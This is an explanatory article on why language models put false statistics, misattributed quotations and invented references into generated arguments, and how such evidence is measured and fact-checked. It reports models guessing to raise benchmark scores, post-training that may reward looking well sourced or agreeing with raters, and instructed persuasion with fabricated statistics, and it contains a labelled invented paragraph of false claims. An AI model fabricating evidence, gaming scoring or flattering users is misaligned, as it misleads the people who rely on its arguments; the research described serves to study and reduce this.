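# False Evidence in Arguments Written by Language Models

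## What false evidence in a generated argument is and where it comes from

A large language model (LLM) is a computer system trained to predict text. Given the beginning of a passage, it assigns a probability to each word, or fragment of a word, that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats the process until the passage is complete. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all write answers, essays and arguments this way. The arguments often include percentages, studies, quotations and court cases, and some of this evidence is false. False evidence is a claim, statistic, quotation or source that is offered in support of a conclusion but is untrue, does not exist, or does not say what the argument attributes to it.

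A user who types "write the case for banning phones in schools" gives the model a conclusion without any evidence for it. The model continues the request the way similar texts continue in its training data, which produces text that resembles support for the conclusion. Published arguments cite figures and name their sources, so generated ones do too, but predicting the next word doesn't include checking whether a figure is true. Many products now add retrieval, which gives the model documents or search results to use as it writes. Retrieval reduces errors, but the model still writes the description of what a document contains and can misreport it.

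### An invented example

The invented paragraph below answers an imaginary request for an argument that universities should ban language models in coursework. Each numbered sentence contains a different kind of false evidence.

> (1) Last year 81% of undergraduate essays contained a made-up reference. (2) Marlowe and Idris (2023), in the *Journal of Assessment Integrity*, found that students who used a chatbot forgot half of their course within a month. (3) Walters and Wilder showed that 55% of the references GPT-4 supplies are fabricated. (4) Francis Bacon warned that "a little learning is a dangerous thing". (5) ChatGPT cannot look up a reference because it has no access to the web. (6) On OpenAI's test of factual questions, the older model o4-mini answered 24% correctly and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini only 22%.

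1. False statistic. No survey stands behind the 81%, although so exact a number looks like a measurement.
2. Nonexistent study. The authors, the journal and the finding are all fictional.
3. Real study, misreported. Walters and Wilder did check 636 references written by OpenAI's models, but 55% was their figure for GPT-3.5. For GPT-4 they found 18%, as *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) recounts.
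4. Real quotation, wrong person. Alexander Pope wrote the line, in *An Essay on Criticism*.
5. Outdated fact. The sentence was true when OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. ChatGPT has since gained a web search.
6. True facts arranged to mislead. Both percentages appear in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025). The same table shows that o4-mini gave wrong answers to 75% of the questions and the newer model to 26%, because the newer model declined to answer about half of them.

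Classifying a faulty reference as a mistake or an invention requires a rule. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) separates references to papers that do not exist from references to real papers with corrupted details, such as a wrong author or year. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, classifies a reference by whether it still identifies a work. A reference to a real work with the wrong year does, but one that combines a real title with another real work's authors does not, so Naboulsi counts it as fabricated.

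### Hallucination, instructed deception and paltering

Hallucination is false or unsupported content that a model states as fact. The term applies whether or not anyone asked for deception, and usually nobody did. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) gives the example of Google's AI Overview, which in February 2025 presented as fact an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers. Google did not intend to mislead anyone, and Shao considers this lack of intent the main difference from human disinformation. Fabrication is the narrower term for evidence that is invented outright, like the Marlowe and Idris study above.

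In instructed deception, by contrast, a person tells the model to use false evidence. *Tailored Truths* (2025) tested how persuasive OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini could become when instructed to use fabricated statistics in debates with people. Such statistics look the same as those a model invents by accident, so a fact-checker can count the false claims in a text but cannot tell from the text what caused them.

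Paltering means misleading someone with statements that are each true, as in sentence 6. A model can do this whether or not it is told to, since anyone who asks for a one-sided case is already asking for selected facts. Sentence 6 would add nothing to a count of false claims, so error rates based on such counts leave out paltering.

### Why models produce false statements

In May 2025, researchers asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Answers that change between attempts are typical of what *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes as confabulation, where a model answers without knowing enough to support any answer.

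The example comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech that offers the most developed explanation of such errors. It treats the two stages of training separately. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. In post-training, developers adjust the resulting "base model" to behave like a useful assistant.

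For pretraining, the argument links writing to a sorting task. Divide all plausible texts into valid ones and errors, and assume, generously, that the training text contains no errors at all. Now mix valid texts from the training distribution half and half with randomly chosen errors, and try to tell them apart. Any language model can serve as the sorter: count a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above a threshold, namely one divided by the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

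*share of generated texts that are errors ≥ 2 × share of texts sorted wrongly − (number of valid texts ÷ number of possible errors) − δ*

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the texts above the threshold and the total probability the training distribution gives them. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities.

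The factor of two comes from the half-and-half mix. An error to which the model assigns a probability above the threshold has only half its share of weight in the sorting task, because errors make up half of the mix, but the model generates it with at least the full threshold probability. Valid texts below the threshold also lead to errors, because a calibrated model must place about as much total probability below the threshold as the training distribution does. Each of those valid texts is too improbable to account for much of that total, so most of the remainder goes to errors.

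Spelling follows patterns, so a model can tell good spelling from bad almost perfectly and rarely misspells. Other facts, such as birthdays, are arbitrary and follow no pattern. Kalai and Vempala (2023) singled out these arbitrary facts in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, and *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) contrasts them with systematic facts, whose truth follows from rules. Much of the evidence in an argument is arbitrary in this sense. For example, no one can derive the share of Norwegian teenagers who smoked in 1998 from a rule.

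The theory estimates a minimum hallucination rate for arbitrary facts such as birthdays. Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them, or 20%, concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else in it. By a method that goes back to Alan Turing, the share of items that appear only once in a sample estimates the chance that the next draw will be something the sample didn't contain. So about one in five further birthday statements will concern a person whose birthday wasn't in the training text. A calibrated base model produces dates for these people too, and each date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. This is the basis for the paper's rule of thumb that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model can be expected to hallucinate on at least 20% of them.

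The exact theorem is a little weaker. It subtracts 2/364, about half a percentage point, for the number of possible wrong dates, and (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* for the sample size *N*. With 100 million statements, the second correction is about 1.5 points, which leaves a floor of roughly 18% before subtracting δ. With one million statements, it is nearly 12 points, and the floor drops to about 8%. Country capitals all appear many times, so their share of one-offs is near zero and the theorem sets no floor above zero. This fits the fact that models rarely get capitals wrong.

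Simulations in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) support the link. Miao and Kearns varied the share of facts that appeared only once in controlled training sets, and hallucination varied with it. They also deliberately worsened calibration by giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples, which in some cases halved the hallucination rate. This fits the theory, which allows a model to hallucinate less if it is less well calibrated.

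### Why post-training leaves errors in place

Post-training removes many errors, including some common misconceptions that models learn from false statements in their training text. Kalai and colleagues argue that the rest persist because of how developers test models. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never lowers a model's score. A guessed birthday, for example, scores 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for declining to answer or admitting ignorance.

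Sentence 6 of the invented argument shows the effect. On accuracy alone, o4-mini beats its successor by two percentage points, but it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. The proposed remedy is to state a penalty for wrong answers in the question. If a wrong answer loses three points and a right answer gains one, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds 75%.

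The version of *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that *Nature* published in April 2026 (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues) added an experiment with four leading models. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. All four models made fewer errors, but their accuracy also fell, from 49% to 42% for OpenAI's GPT-5. When the instructions stated how the test would score errors and abstentions, the same safeguard raised every model's score. This is good evidence that accuracy rankings discourage developers from adopting a safeguard that works, but it does not measure how much of the false content in a released model comes from that pressure. Human raters also tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so post-training can reward agreement over accuracy. Training a model specifically to persuade can add further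 errors.

The theorem covers only calibrated base models. Kalai and colleagues point out that a database with a calculator could answer a fixed list of questions, reply "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinate. Such a system is badly calibrated, so the bound does not apply to it. Assistants that have gone through post-training often lose their calibration as well, and no one can infer their error rate from the share of one-off facts. This work therefore does not show that hallucination is inevitable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a separate proof that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs, but that proof defines hallucination as any mismatch with the correct output, which seems to include an honest "I don't know".

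*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) makes a sharper objection: models don't guess at all, because guessing implies an alternative and a model only ever generates text. But "I don't know" is also text, and training can make it more or less probable. On this view, it is hard to explain why one OpenAI model abstained on 52% of the test questions and another on 1%.

The framework fits arguments less neatly than it fits birthdays. It counts a whole response as an error if any part of it is false, so the chance of an error grows quickly with length. If an argument makes ten claims that are each 98% likely to be true, and the errors are independent, there is an 18% chance that at least one claim is false.

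### Why references are especially prone to invention

References list surnames, year, title, journal, volume and pages in a fixed order, but their content is thinly documented. *GhostCite* (2026) describes how a model can fill in this template with names and venues that are probable in the field and produce a reference to a work nobody wrote. Niimi (2025) reports an example in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*. When asked for recent papers on a method of ranking customers, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 returned a nonexistent 2010 article attributed to Chitturi, Raghunathan and two others. Some of the author names, the opening of the title and the journal all come from different real publications.

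Niimi had GPT-4.1 write 100 references on twenty computer science topics without access to search, and checked each by hand. Fifteen were fully correct, 68 matched a real paper but got details wrong, and 17 matched no real paper. Among references to real papers, accuracy rose with the logarithm of the paper's citation count (a correlation of 0.75). The model began to shift from piecing bibliographic records together to recalling them at around 90 citations, and recalled them almost verbatim from about 1,250. It got titles and first authors right at the lowest citation counts, but co-authors and journals only at roughly a thousand citations. The accuracy of the year showed no relation to citation count.

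Niimi could not observe how often a work appears in training text, so used citation count as a proxy. The sample is also small and covers one model in one field. Other findings are consistent with Niimi's, though. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) reports that when the authors in an invented reference match real people, those people tend to be unusually productive and highly cited. Their names are the ones that appear most often in training text.

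Facts that appear only once in the training data cannot alone explain the pattern, because even an obscure paper is usually listed on a personal web page, in a CV and in a few reference lists. Kalai and colleagues concede this in the *Nature* version and suggest that a neural network is a less reliable store of titles than a database. Niimi's thresholds fit that suggestion, because five mentions are hardly better than one if a record needs dozens before recall begins to replace guessing.

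The wording of the request also affects how often models fabricate references. Naboulsi tested twelve openly available models, both base and post-trained, on 900 questions, a third of which have no correct reference. Asking for at least two citations raised the estimated share of post-trained models' answers with a fabricated reference from 34% to 74%. Asking only for a longer answer raised it to 45%, so length explains a minor part of the increase. Naboulsi's preregistered checking procedure gives a smaller increase, from 32% to 57%. Base models rarely cited anything.

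Naboulsi suspected that post-training rewards answers for looking well sourced, and predicted that, if so, fabrication would grow fastest for real but obscure works, but it grew about as fast for famous ones. Naboulsi's verdict on the reward explanation is "possibly, but not proven", because a model that was just following the instruction to supply two references would behave the same way.

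## Why checking the facts of an argument is harder than judging its style

*Auditing Counterfire* (Verma, Jaidka and Churina, 2024) was an early attempt to grade arguments written by language models. The study covered 32,000 counter-arguments to 2,000 political posts on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. An older system called Candela wrote 2,000 of the replies. The rest came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, Koala-13B and PaLM 2, and from versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Koala with extra training on forum replies. Each prompt contained the post, some evidence from Wikipedia and four news outlets, and an instruction about style. For example, the "reciprocity" style meant drawing the reader out with questions, and the "justification" style meant reporting facts and giving personal or statistical evidence with references.

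Crowd workers judged the style of a sample of the replies by answering yes-or-no questions about each one, a task that should take about 30 seconds, according to their instructions. Verma and colleagues estimated from the workers' agreement with one another that a worker's label was right 97% of the time for reciprocity and 77% of the time for justification. For justification, workers only had to decide whether a reply "contains facts, links, or evidence from other sources", not whether the facts were true.

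Verma and colleagues measured "fact integration" by comparing each reply with the supplied evidence using BERTScore, which matches each word in one text with the most similar word in the other, taking context into account, and averages the similarities. The three models without extra training averaged about 0.73.

A score that measures how closely a reply matches the supplied evidence cannot detect a false claim. For a post about vaccination, the supplied evidence included the statement that about 1 percent of US parents get exemptions for their children. A reply that changed this to 10 percent would keep almost every word and score almost the same, while a reply that used a true fact from elsewhere would score lower. A faithful copy of an incorrect passage would also score well. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed the retrieval system worked perfectly. PaLM 2 answered one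 post about privacy with items labelled "Evidence 1" and "Evidence 2", on open data and data journalism. Neither item matches the evidence the paper prints for that post.

Verma and colleagues warn that it would be dangerous to train models on the collection without first masking or verifying its factual references. A model trained on the unchecked text could learn to sound well sourced.

Yeginbergen, Oronoz and Agerri (2025), in *Dynamic Knowledge Integration for Evidence-Driven Counter-Argument Generation with Large Language Models*, argue that BERTScore and similar measures fail to capture human judgements of counter-arguments. They had people and language models rate factuality separately from persuasiveness, each on a three-point scale. Separate ratings are an improvement, but a factuality rating is only an impression unless the rater looks up the facts.

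### From a text to a verdict in six steps

A fact-checkable claim is a statement that someone can compare with the world or a source and find true or false. Most automatic checkers of long texts follow FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023. It splits a text into small "atomic" claims and calculates the share that a trusted source supports. SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a language model to split the text and then searches the web for evidence on each claim.

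A complete check has six steps, and each can fail. Take this invented sentence from an argument for banning phones in schools:

> After the town banned phones, bullying there fell by 40%, as Okafor and Lind (2022) found, so bans work.

Suppose the study exists, but it recorded a 40% fall in reports of online bullying at three schools that volunteered and that introduced anti-bullying lessons in the same year.

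1. Split the text into claims. A model might turn the middle of the sentence into "Okafor and Lind found that the ban cut bullying by 40%", which credits the study with a finding about causes. It might also split too finely and produce "bullying fell", which nobody can check without a place and a date. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ElementCheck*, call these problems semantic drift and over-decomposition. Their system maps the links between the things that a sentence names and checks simple sentences whole. It takes a sentence apart only if the chain of links is long or the map falls into separate pieces.
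2. Restore missing context. "The town" needs a name, which may be several paragraphs back. If the argument discusses two towns and the checker picks the wrong one, it will check a claim that the argument never made. The checker that Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) built in *DeepFact* reads the whole document to avoid this.
3. Choose what to check. Checkers usually skip opinions and instructions. "Bans work" looks like an opinion, so a filter may drop the very conclusion that the other claims are there to support.
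4. Find sources. A web search may return news stories that repeat the 40% without the details. ElementCheck's default is to read ten search snippets, and a snippet is unlikely to mention that only three schools took part.
5. Judge support. With the study open, the checker still has to notice that reports of online bullying are not the same as bullying. Language models tend to approve too much. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *EAVer*, tested several of them without web search on two collections of claims. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 69% of the unsupported claims in one collection and 42% in the other, and the small open model Qwen3-8B accepted about 90% in both.
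6. Combine the verdicts. If the checker approves three claims and rejects only "bans work", FActScore's method makes the sentence 75% accurate. ElementCheck's rule is that one refuted part refutes the whole sentence. Neither rule considers how much the argument depends on the part that failed, and neither catches paltering.

Small error rates add up over these six steps, as they do over the claims in a long argument. If each step independently goes right 95% of the time, all six go right only about 74% of the time.

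### Three questions about a citation

A reader can ask three things about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it contains the claim attributed to it, and whether it supports the conclusion. In the invented sentence, Okafor and Lind's study exists, but it does not report a 40% fall in bullying across the town. Even if it did, the anti-bullying lessons could explain the fall, so the study would not show that bans work.

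A catalogue search usually settles whether a source exists, but someone has to read the source to find out what it contains. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, tested how well language models can check claims against court decisions. They built 3,396 short claims from 85 recent decisions of New York's highest court, of the kind lawyers put in brackets after a citation. The decision supported a quarter of the claims and contradicted half, and the remaining quarter introduced something that the decision did not contain. Seven models received each claim with the full text of the decision and had to sort the claims into these three categories.

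The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, was 97% accurate, though it also helped to build the test, which may have given it an advantage. Across all seven models, 4% of the contradicted claims were accepted as supported, compared with 15% of the claims that were absent from the decision. A model can detect a contradiction by finding the conflicting sentence, but it must search the whole document to establish that a claim is absent. The hardest absent claims added a plausible precedent that the decision never cited. The models judged these correctly 72% of the time on average, but Meta's Llama 3.3 70B did so only 24% of the time.

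Background knowledge was one cause of error. One claim described an appeal as concerning "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident", but the decision gave only the section number of the traffic law. Many models marked the claim as supported, apparently by drawing on background knowledge of what the section covers. Demir and Canbaz count this as an error because the task was to judge the text alone. A lawyer might be more forgiving, but a model that relies on background knowledge can also approve a citation because the claim sounds right, whatever the source contains.

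One document is not enough to establish whether the evidence supports a conclusion. Huang and colleagues distinguish "supported by a text" from "supported by scientific consensus", because a source may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. A checker that only compares claims with their cited sources will miss these problems, as well as any claims that have no citation.

### What a check costs

A rater can judge style from the page alone. Each factual claim needs outside evidence, so the work grows with the number of claims.

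Huang and colleagues had specialists check 944 claims from research reports written by AI systems. The work took over 400 expert hours, or about 25 minutes per claim, including three rounds of review after the first check. The first check took roughly two-thirds of that time, or about 17 minutes per claim.

At 17 minutes per claim, one expert would need more than 10 hours to check a persuasive conversation with 37 fact-checkable claims, a number from one of the experiments described later. At 25 minutes per claim, it would take more than 15 hours. These times are probably too long for everyday arguments, because Huang and colleagues chose technical claims that were important or likely to be wrong. But if each claim needed only a simple lookup, assumed to take five minutes, the check would still take about three hours. By comparison, the Counterfire workers needed about 30 seconds to label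 the style of a reply.

Experts can also make mistakes when they check claims at length. Huang and colleagues hid test claims with known answers among the claims that specialists checked. The specialists were PhD-level researchers working in their own fields, and they knew that their full pay depended on hidden tests, but they judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly. Most of these claims contained planted errors, so the specialists probably went wrong mainly by accepting false claims. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% after they reviewed the verdicts and evidence of three successive AI checkers.

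Software has reduced the cost of checking much more than the difficulty. Huang and colleagues' checker, DeepFact-Eval, costs $1.16 per claim when run on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, or about $43 for the 37-claim conversation. Checking related claims in groups of ten lowers the cost to about $8 but also lowers accuracy from 83% to 76%.

### Good grades and false sources

A judgement of quality could replace a fact-check if well-argued text were usually accurate. Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026) scored quality and accuracy separately in *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*. Three older models answered 21 questions from the exam's writing test, each with three types of prompt. Seven legal academics graded the 189 answers out of 100, and a law graduate then checked all 3,016 mentions of laws and precedents. The table shows the results for the plainest prompt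 and for the fullest one, which added sample answers and the relevant statutes.

| Model | Prompt | Average grade | False mentions of laws and precedents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Question only | 16.2 | 12 of 103 (12%) |
| GPT-4o | With samples and statutes | 17.6 | 17 of 166 (10%) |
| o3 | Question only | 29.8 | 236 of 681 (35%) |
| o3 | With samples and statutes | 30.5 | 126 of 552 (23%) |
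| Claude 3 Opus | Question only | 22.3 | 21 of 144 (15%) |
| Claude 3 Opus | With samples and statutes | 37.1 | 18 of 356 (5%) |

OpenAI's o3 earned much higher grades than GPT-4o, although a far larger share of its legal sources were false. It also cited several times as many sources, so its answers contained more real ones. Claude 3 Opus, when given the statutes, had both the highest grade and the lowest share of false sources. Readers therefore can't tell from a good grade whether an answer's sources are real, and someone still has to check the citations.

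Graders in the study by Choi and colleagues commented on 104 of the answers, and seven of these comments concerned laws or precedents that o3 had invented. The law graduate found 539 false mentions in o3's 63 answers. Comments were optional, so the graders may have noticed more than they wrote down, but nobody could have estimated the number of false sources from their comments.

There is less evidence on whether raters prefer a confident style to accuracy. None of the studies here tested this directly by comparing equally accurate replies that differed in confidence. Verma and colleagues had 1,879 people rank replies by persuasiveness and concluded that people preferred the reciprocal style to the evidence-based one. However, their average ranks for GPT-3.5's replies suggest the opposite: 2.56 for evidence-based replies and 2.93 for reciprocal ones, where lower is better. The result therefore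 doesn't settle whether the appearance of evidence persuades readers.

Automatic judges of argument quality can also miss false evidence. Verma and colleagues used scoring software from Project Debater, IBM's debating system, which gave Koala's plain replies 0.89 out of 1 for argument quality and GPT-3.5's 0.74. Human raters preferred GPT-3.5 on every measure, including logic and relevance. Neither the software nor the raters checked any facts. Zheng and colleagues did ask models to judge facts, and the models mostly answered "supported". This fits a bias towards plausible text, but it could also come from a general tendency to give that answer.

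Questioning the model that made a claim is no substitute for finding a source. *Validating LLM Output?*, a notice from MIT's Industrial Liaison Program, reports research in which generative AI argued more forcefully when users questioned its output.

### Are automated checkers closing the gap?

The best counterargument is that automated checking is improving quickly. Huang and colleagues ran SAFE on their benchmark of research claims, and it was right 56% of the time. About 60% of the claims are supported, so a checker that approved everything would have done better. DeepFact-Eval reached 83% with the same underlying model and 87% with the newer GPT-5. It searches broadly for relevant documents and then asks detailed follow-up questions about each one, whereas SAFE relies on search snippets.

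Zheng and colleagues also report progress. On their two collections, SAFE accepted 64% and 66% of the unsupported claims, while their own system, EAVer, accepted 42% and 36%. EAVer groups related claims and reuses what it finds, so it needs about three searches per text, compared with SAFE's 107. But EAVer still misses more than a third of the unsupported claims, which makes it a weak safeguard.

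SAFE also made opposite errors in the two studies. It accepted too many of the claims that Zheng and colleagues used, but it rejected about 59% of the supported research claims, often because it found no matching snippet. A checker's accuracy on one type of text is therefore a poor predictor of its accuracy on another.

Checking a claim is easier when the checker already has the right source. The standard test of this is LLM-AggreFact, which pairs each of 29,320 claims from eleven datasets with a document. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, report the highest published average as of November 2026, 79.5%, for a product that their company sells. The next system is within a tenth of a point, well inside the margin of error. GauntletScore has several models check each part of a claim and counts a contradiction only if two of them agree. On average, it accepts 82% of the supported claims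 and flags 77% of the unsupported ones.

Suppose that 7 of the 37 claims in the earlier conversation are false, and that GauntletScore performs as well on them as it did on the benchmark. It would catch all but one or two of the false claims. It would also flag about five of the 30 true claims, so about half of its warnings would be wrong. Someone would still have to check the flagged claims, but there would be about eleven of them instead of 37. This estimate also assumes that someone has already found the right document for every claim.

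Some of the measured errors may be mistakes in the benchmarks. On Factcheck-Bench, an older set of claims, the checker DeepFact-Eval first agreed with the labels 82% of the time. Huang and colleagues had the disagreements judged again, and their estimate of its accuracy rose to 93%. But reviewing only the disagreements can only raise the score, because it leaves out cases where the checker and the label are both wrong.

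Professional methods also help. Chen, He and Li (2026), in *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*, gave AI fact-checkers a condensed version of the public guidelines of the news agency Agence France-Presse. On AVeriTeC, a benchmark of real-world claims, this raised the checkers' scores by 1.5 to 6.3 points on macro-F1, a measure that gives each type of verdict equal weight. But they still name finding evidence and verifying claims as the main difficulties.

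Crowds of volunteers can also check facts. *CoVer* (2026) cites research in which community fact-checks, such as Community Notes on the social network X, were as accurate as those of experts. But community checks usually arrive too late to stop a false claim's early spread, and organised groups can manipulate the ratings.

### When the fact-check itself is wrong

Automated checkers also write explanations, which can be convincing even when the verdict is wrong. Han, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Detection*, measured how this affects readers. In their system, ED2D, two teams of AI agents debate whether a claim is true, using evidence from Wikipedia, and a panel of AI judges decides. ED2D correctly judged about 78% of 448 claims that the fact-checking site Snopes had reviewed in the first half of 2025.

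They then recruited 200 people, who each judged ten true and ten false claims. Half judged claims that ED2D had classified correctly, and half judged claims it had got wrong. Within each half, groups of 25 saw no explanation, ED2D's explanation, the Snopes explanation, or both. The table shows how often participants judged the claims correctly.

| Claims | No explanation | ED2D only | Snopes only | Both |
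|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, ED2D right | 64% | 80% | 86% | 88% |
| True, ED2D right | 67% | 81% | 89% | 92% |
| False, ED2D wrong | 60% | 42% | 81% | 68% |
| True, ED2D wrong | 69% | 52% | 83% | 76% |

ED2D helped readers almost as much as the professionals did when it was right, but when it was wrong, it lowered their accuracy by about 17 points, to roughly the level of guessing. Showing a wrong ED2D explanation beside a Snopes explanation also lowered readers' accuracy on false claims from 81% to 68%. Participants were misled even though they knew that some explanations might be AI-generated and unreliable, and earned bonuses for correct answers.

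In practice, readers would see a mixture of right and wrong verdicts. If ED2D's effects stayed the same and its errors were as common as they were on the Snopes claims, readers' accuracy would rise by about ten points on false claims and six on true ones. So an imperfect checker can still be better than none. The estimate is rough because the groups were small and no group saw both right and wrong verdicts. Readers who saw both might trust ED2D less after catching obvious errors, or stop looking at its evidence after finding it usually right.

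The specialists in Huang and colleagues' study were harder to mislead than ED2D's readers. They switched to the wrong answer about one time in six when they had judged a hidden claim correctly and the AI checker was wrong, and they accepted the correction about four times in five when they were wrong and the checker was right. Expertise probably helped, but the procedure may have helped too. The specialists judged each claim before they saw the checker's verdict and changed a label only if the checker offered stronger evidence, whereas ED2D's readers saw its verdict and explanation before making any judgement of their own.

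## How often generated text is false in benchmarks and citation audits

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, has at least three published hallucination rates. Its rate was a little over 25%, the lowest of any model, in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a quiz run by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis. The citation audit *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* found a rate of 57%, the highest of ten models. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a test of long conversations, found a rate of 80%.

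The rates differ so much mainly because they are fractions of different things:

| Kind of test | What counts as an error | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (AA-Omniscience) | A wrong answer | Questions the model did not answer correctly |
| Reference lists | A reference with no close match in three databases | References the model supplied |
| Long answers on law, research and medicine (HalluHard) | A claim whose cited source does not exist or does not support it | Claims sampled from the answers |
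| Coding answers (HalluHard) | An answer with at least one invented package or function | Answers |

The hallucination rate also depends on how difficult the test is. Fan and colleagues note that the rate for OpenAI's GPT-5 models can be as low as about 1% on LongFact, a set of questions about well-documented topics, even without web search. GPT-5 averaged 72% on their own, deliberately hard test.

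### Questions answered from memory

AA-Omniscience is a closed-book test. Models answer short factual questions about law, health, business, software and other subjects from memory, and they may decline to answer. Artificial Analysis reports three figures:

- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions on which the model gives a wrong answer, as opposed to a partial answer or none.
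- The index, now called the net score, adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and ignores abstentions. It runs from −100 to 100.

Suppose a model has an accuracy of 62% and a hallucination rate of 50%. Out of 100 questions, it gets 62 right. Half of the remaining 38 are wrong answers, so its index is 62 − 19 = 43. Only 19 of its 81 right or wrong answers are false, so reading "50% hallucination" as half of the model's answers being false would overestimate the share by about a factor of two.

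In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a hallucination rate of roughly 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from roughly 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while accuracy rose by about four points. Astra's index on the *AA-Omniscience* scoreboard is 43 or 44, depending on the setting, which implies an accuracy of about 62%. If that accuracy is right, wrong answers fell from about 39 per 100 questions to about 19.

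In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed from its test the questions that had become too easy or that it had made public, and added new ones (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The test now has 3,000 questions, all private, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

On the current scoreboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The net score is accuracy minus the percentage of wrong answers, so Fable 5.2 gives 12 wrong answers per 100 questions. Its hallucination rate, the share of the 21 questions it misses that it answers wrongly, is about 57%, give or take six points for rounding. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rate, 4%, so they give at most four or five wrong answers per 100 questions. They also know less than Fable 5.2, or at least answer fewer questions. No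 model except Fable 5.2 has a net score above 64, so neither Gemini model can have an accuracy much above 65% at the settings with the 4% rate.

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model does not answer correctly, so the most accurate model can have a rate more than ten times that of its rivals. For an accurate model, these questions are few and hard. Fable 5.2 gives a wrong answer to more than half of them, while the Gemini models almost always decline to answer. The scoring allows either approach. A wrong answer loses one point, so guessing raises the expected net score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%.

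Partial knowledge may also encourage models to guess. Fan and colleagues asked several models 350 short questions, including some about fictitious artworks and research papers and some about real but obscure ones. The models tended to decline to answer about the fictitious items and to guess about the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that real items, unlike fictitious ones, leave a few traces in the training text, enough to make a guess worthwhile.

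A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%, on the older set of questions because it declined or only partly answered nearly every question it could not answer correctly.

Readers of a generated argument don't see what the model declined to say, so the relevant figure for them is the share of wrong answers among those the model gave. For Fable 5.2, this is about 12 out of 91, or 13%, excluding partial answers. That is still high, but Artificial Analysis chose the questions for their difficulty, and the model could not look anything up.

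In November 2025 the best index was 4.8, and only three models gave more right answers than wrong ones. Over a year, the best index rose to 67. The actual progress is probably greater than this rise suggests, because most models score lower on the new questions than on the old ones.

### Long answers with citations

Writing a longer text is closer to writing an argument than answering a quiz question with one right answer is, because the model makes many claims and chooses most of them itself.

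Fan and colleagues assembled 950 opening questions for HalluHard, with 250 each on legal cases, academic research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. One medical question is about the role of protein kinase inhibitors in treating cancer. After the first answer, another language model generates two follow-up questions in the role of the user. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

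To limit costs, they scored 100 conversations in each of the first three subjects and up to five claims per answer. An AI judge searched the web, opened the cited sources, including PDFs, and decided whether each source existed and supported the claim. Programming answers rarely cite anything, so the judge checked them for invented packages and functions and failed the whole answer if it found one. The table shows the error rates of the two models that they tested both with and without web search.

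| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45% | 84% | 86% | 26% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 33% | 30% | 29% | 29% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 34% | 75% | 74% | 32% | 54% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 36% | 53% | 49% | 16% | 38% |

Opus 4.5 with search had the best average in the study, at 30%. That average mixes two denominators, because three of the columns are percentages of claims and the coding column is a percentage of answers.

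The 60% is also not the share of claims that are false, because a true claim counts as a hallucination if the model attaches it to the wrong source. A model without search has to cite from memory, and Naboulsi's experiments, described earlier, suggest that requiring citations itself produces many of the bad ones. Many of the errors are real misreadings, however. In one example, a model wrote that the SimpleQA question set covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the right paper, but that paper requires answers that do not change over time.

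The judge also makes some errors. Two postgraduates checked about 120 claims from ten research answers. The judge agreed with them 88% of the time about whether a source supported the claim, and they agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. That is good enough to distinguish a rate of 30% from one of 60%, but small differences between models may mean little.

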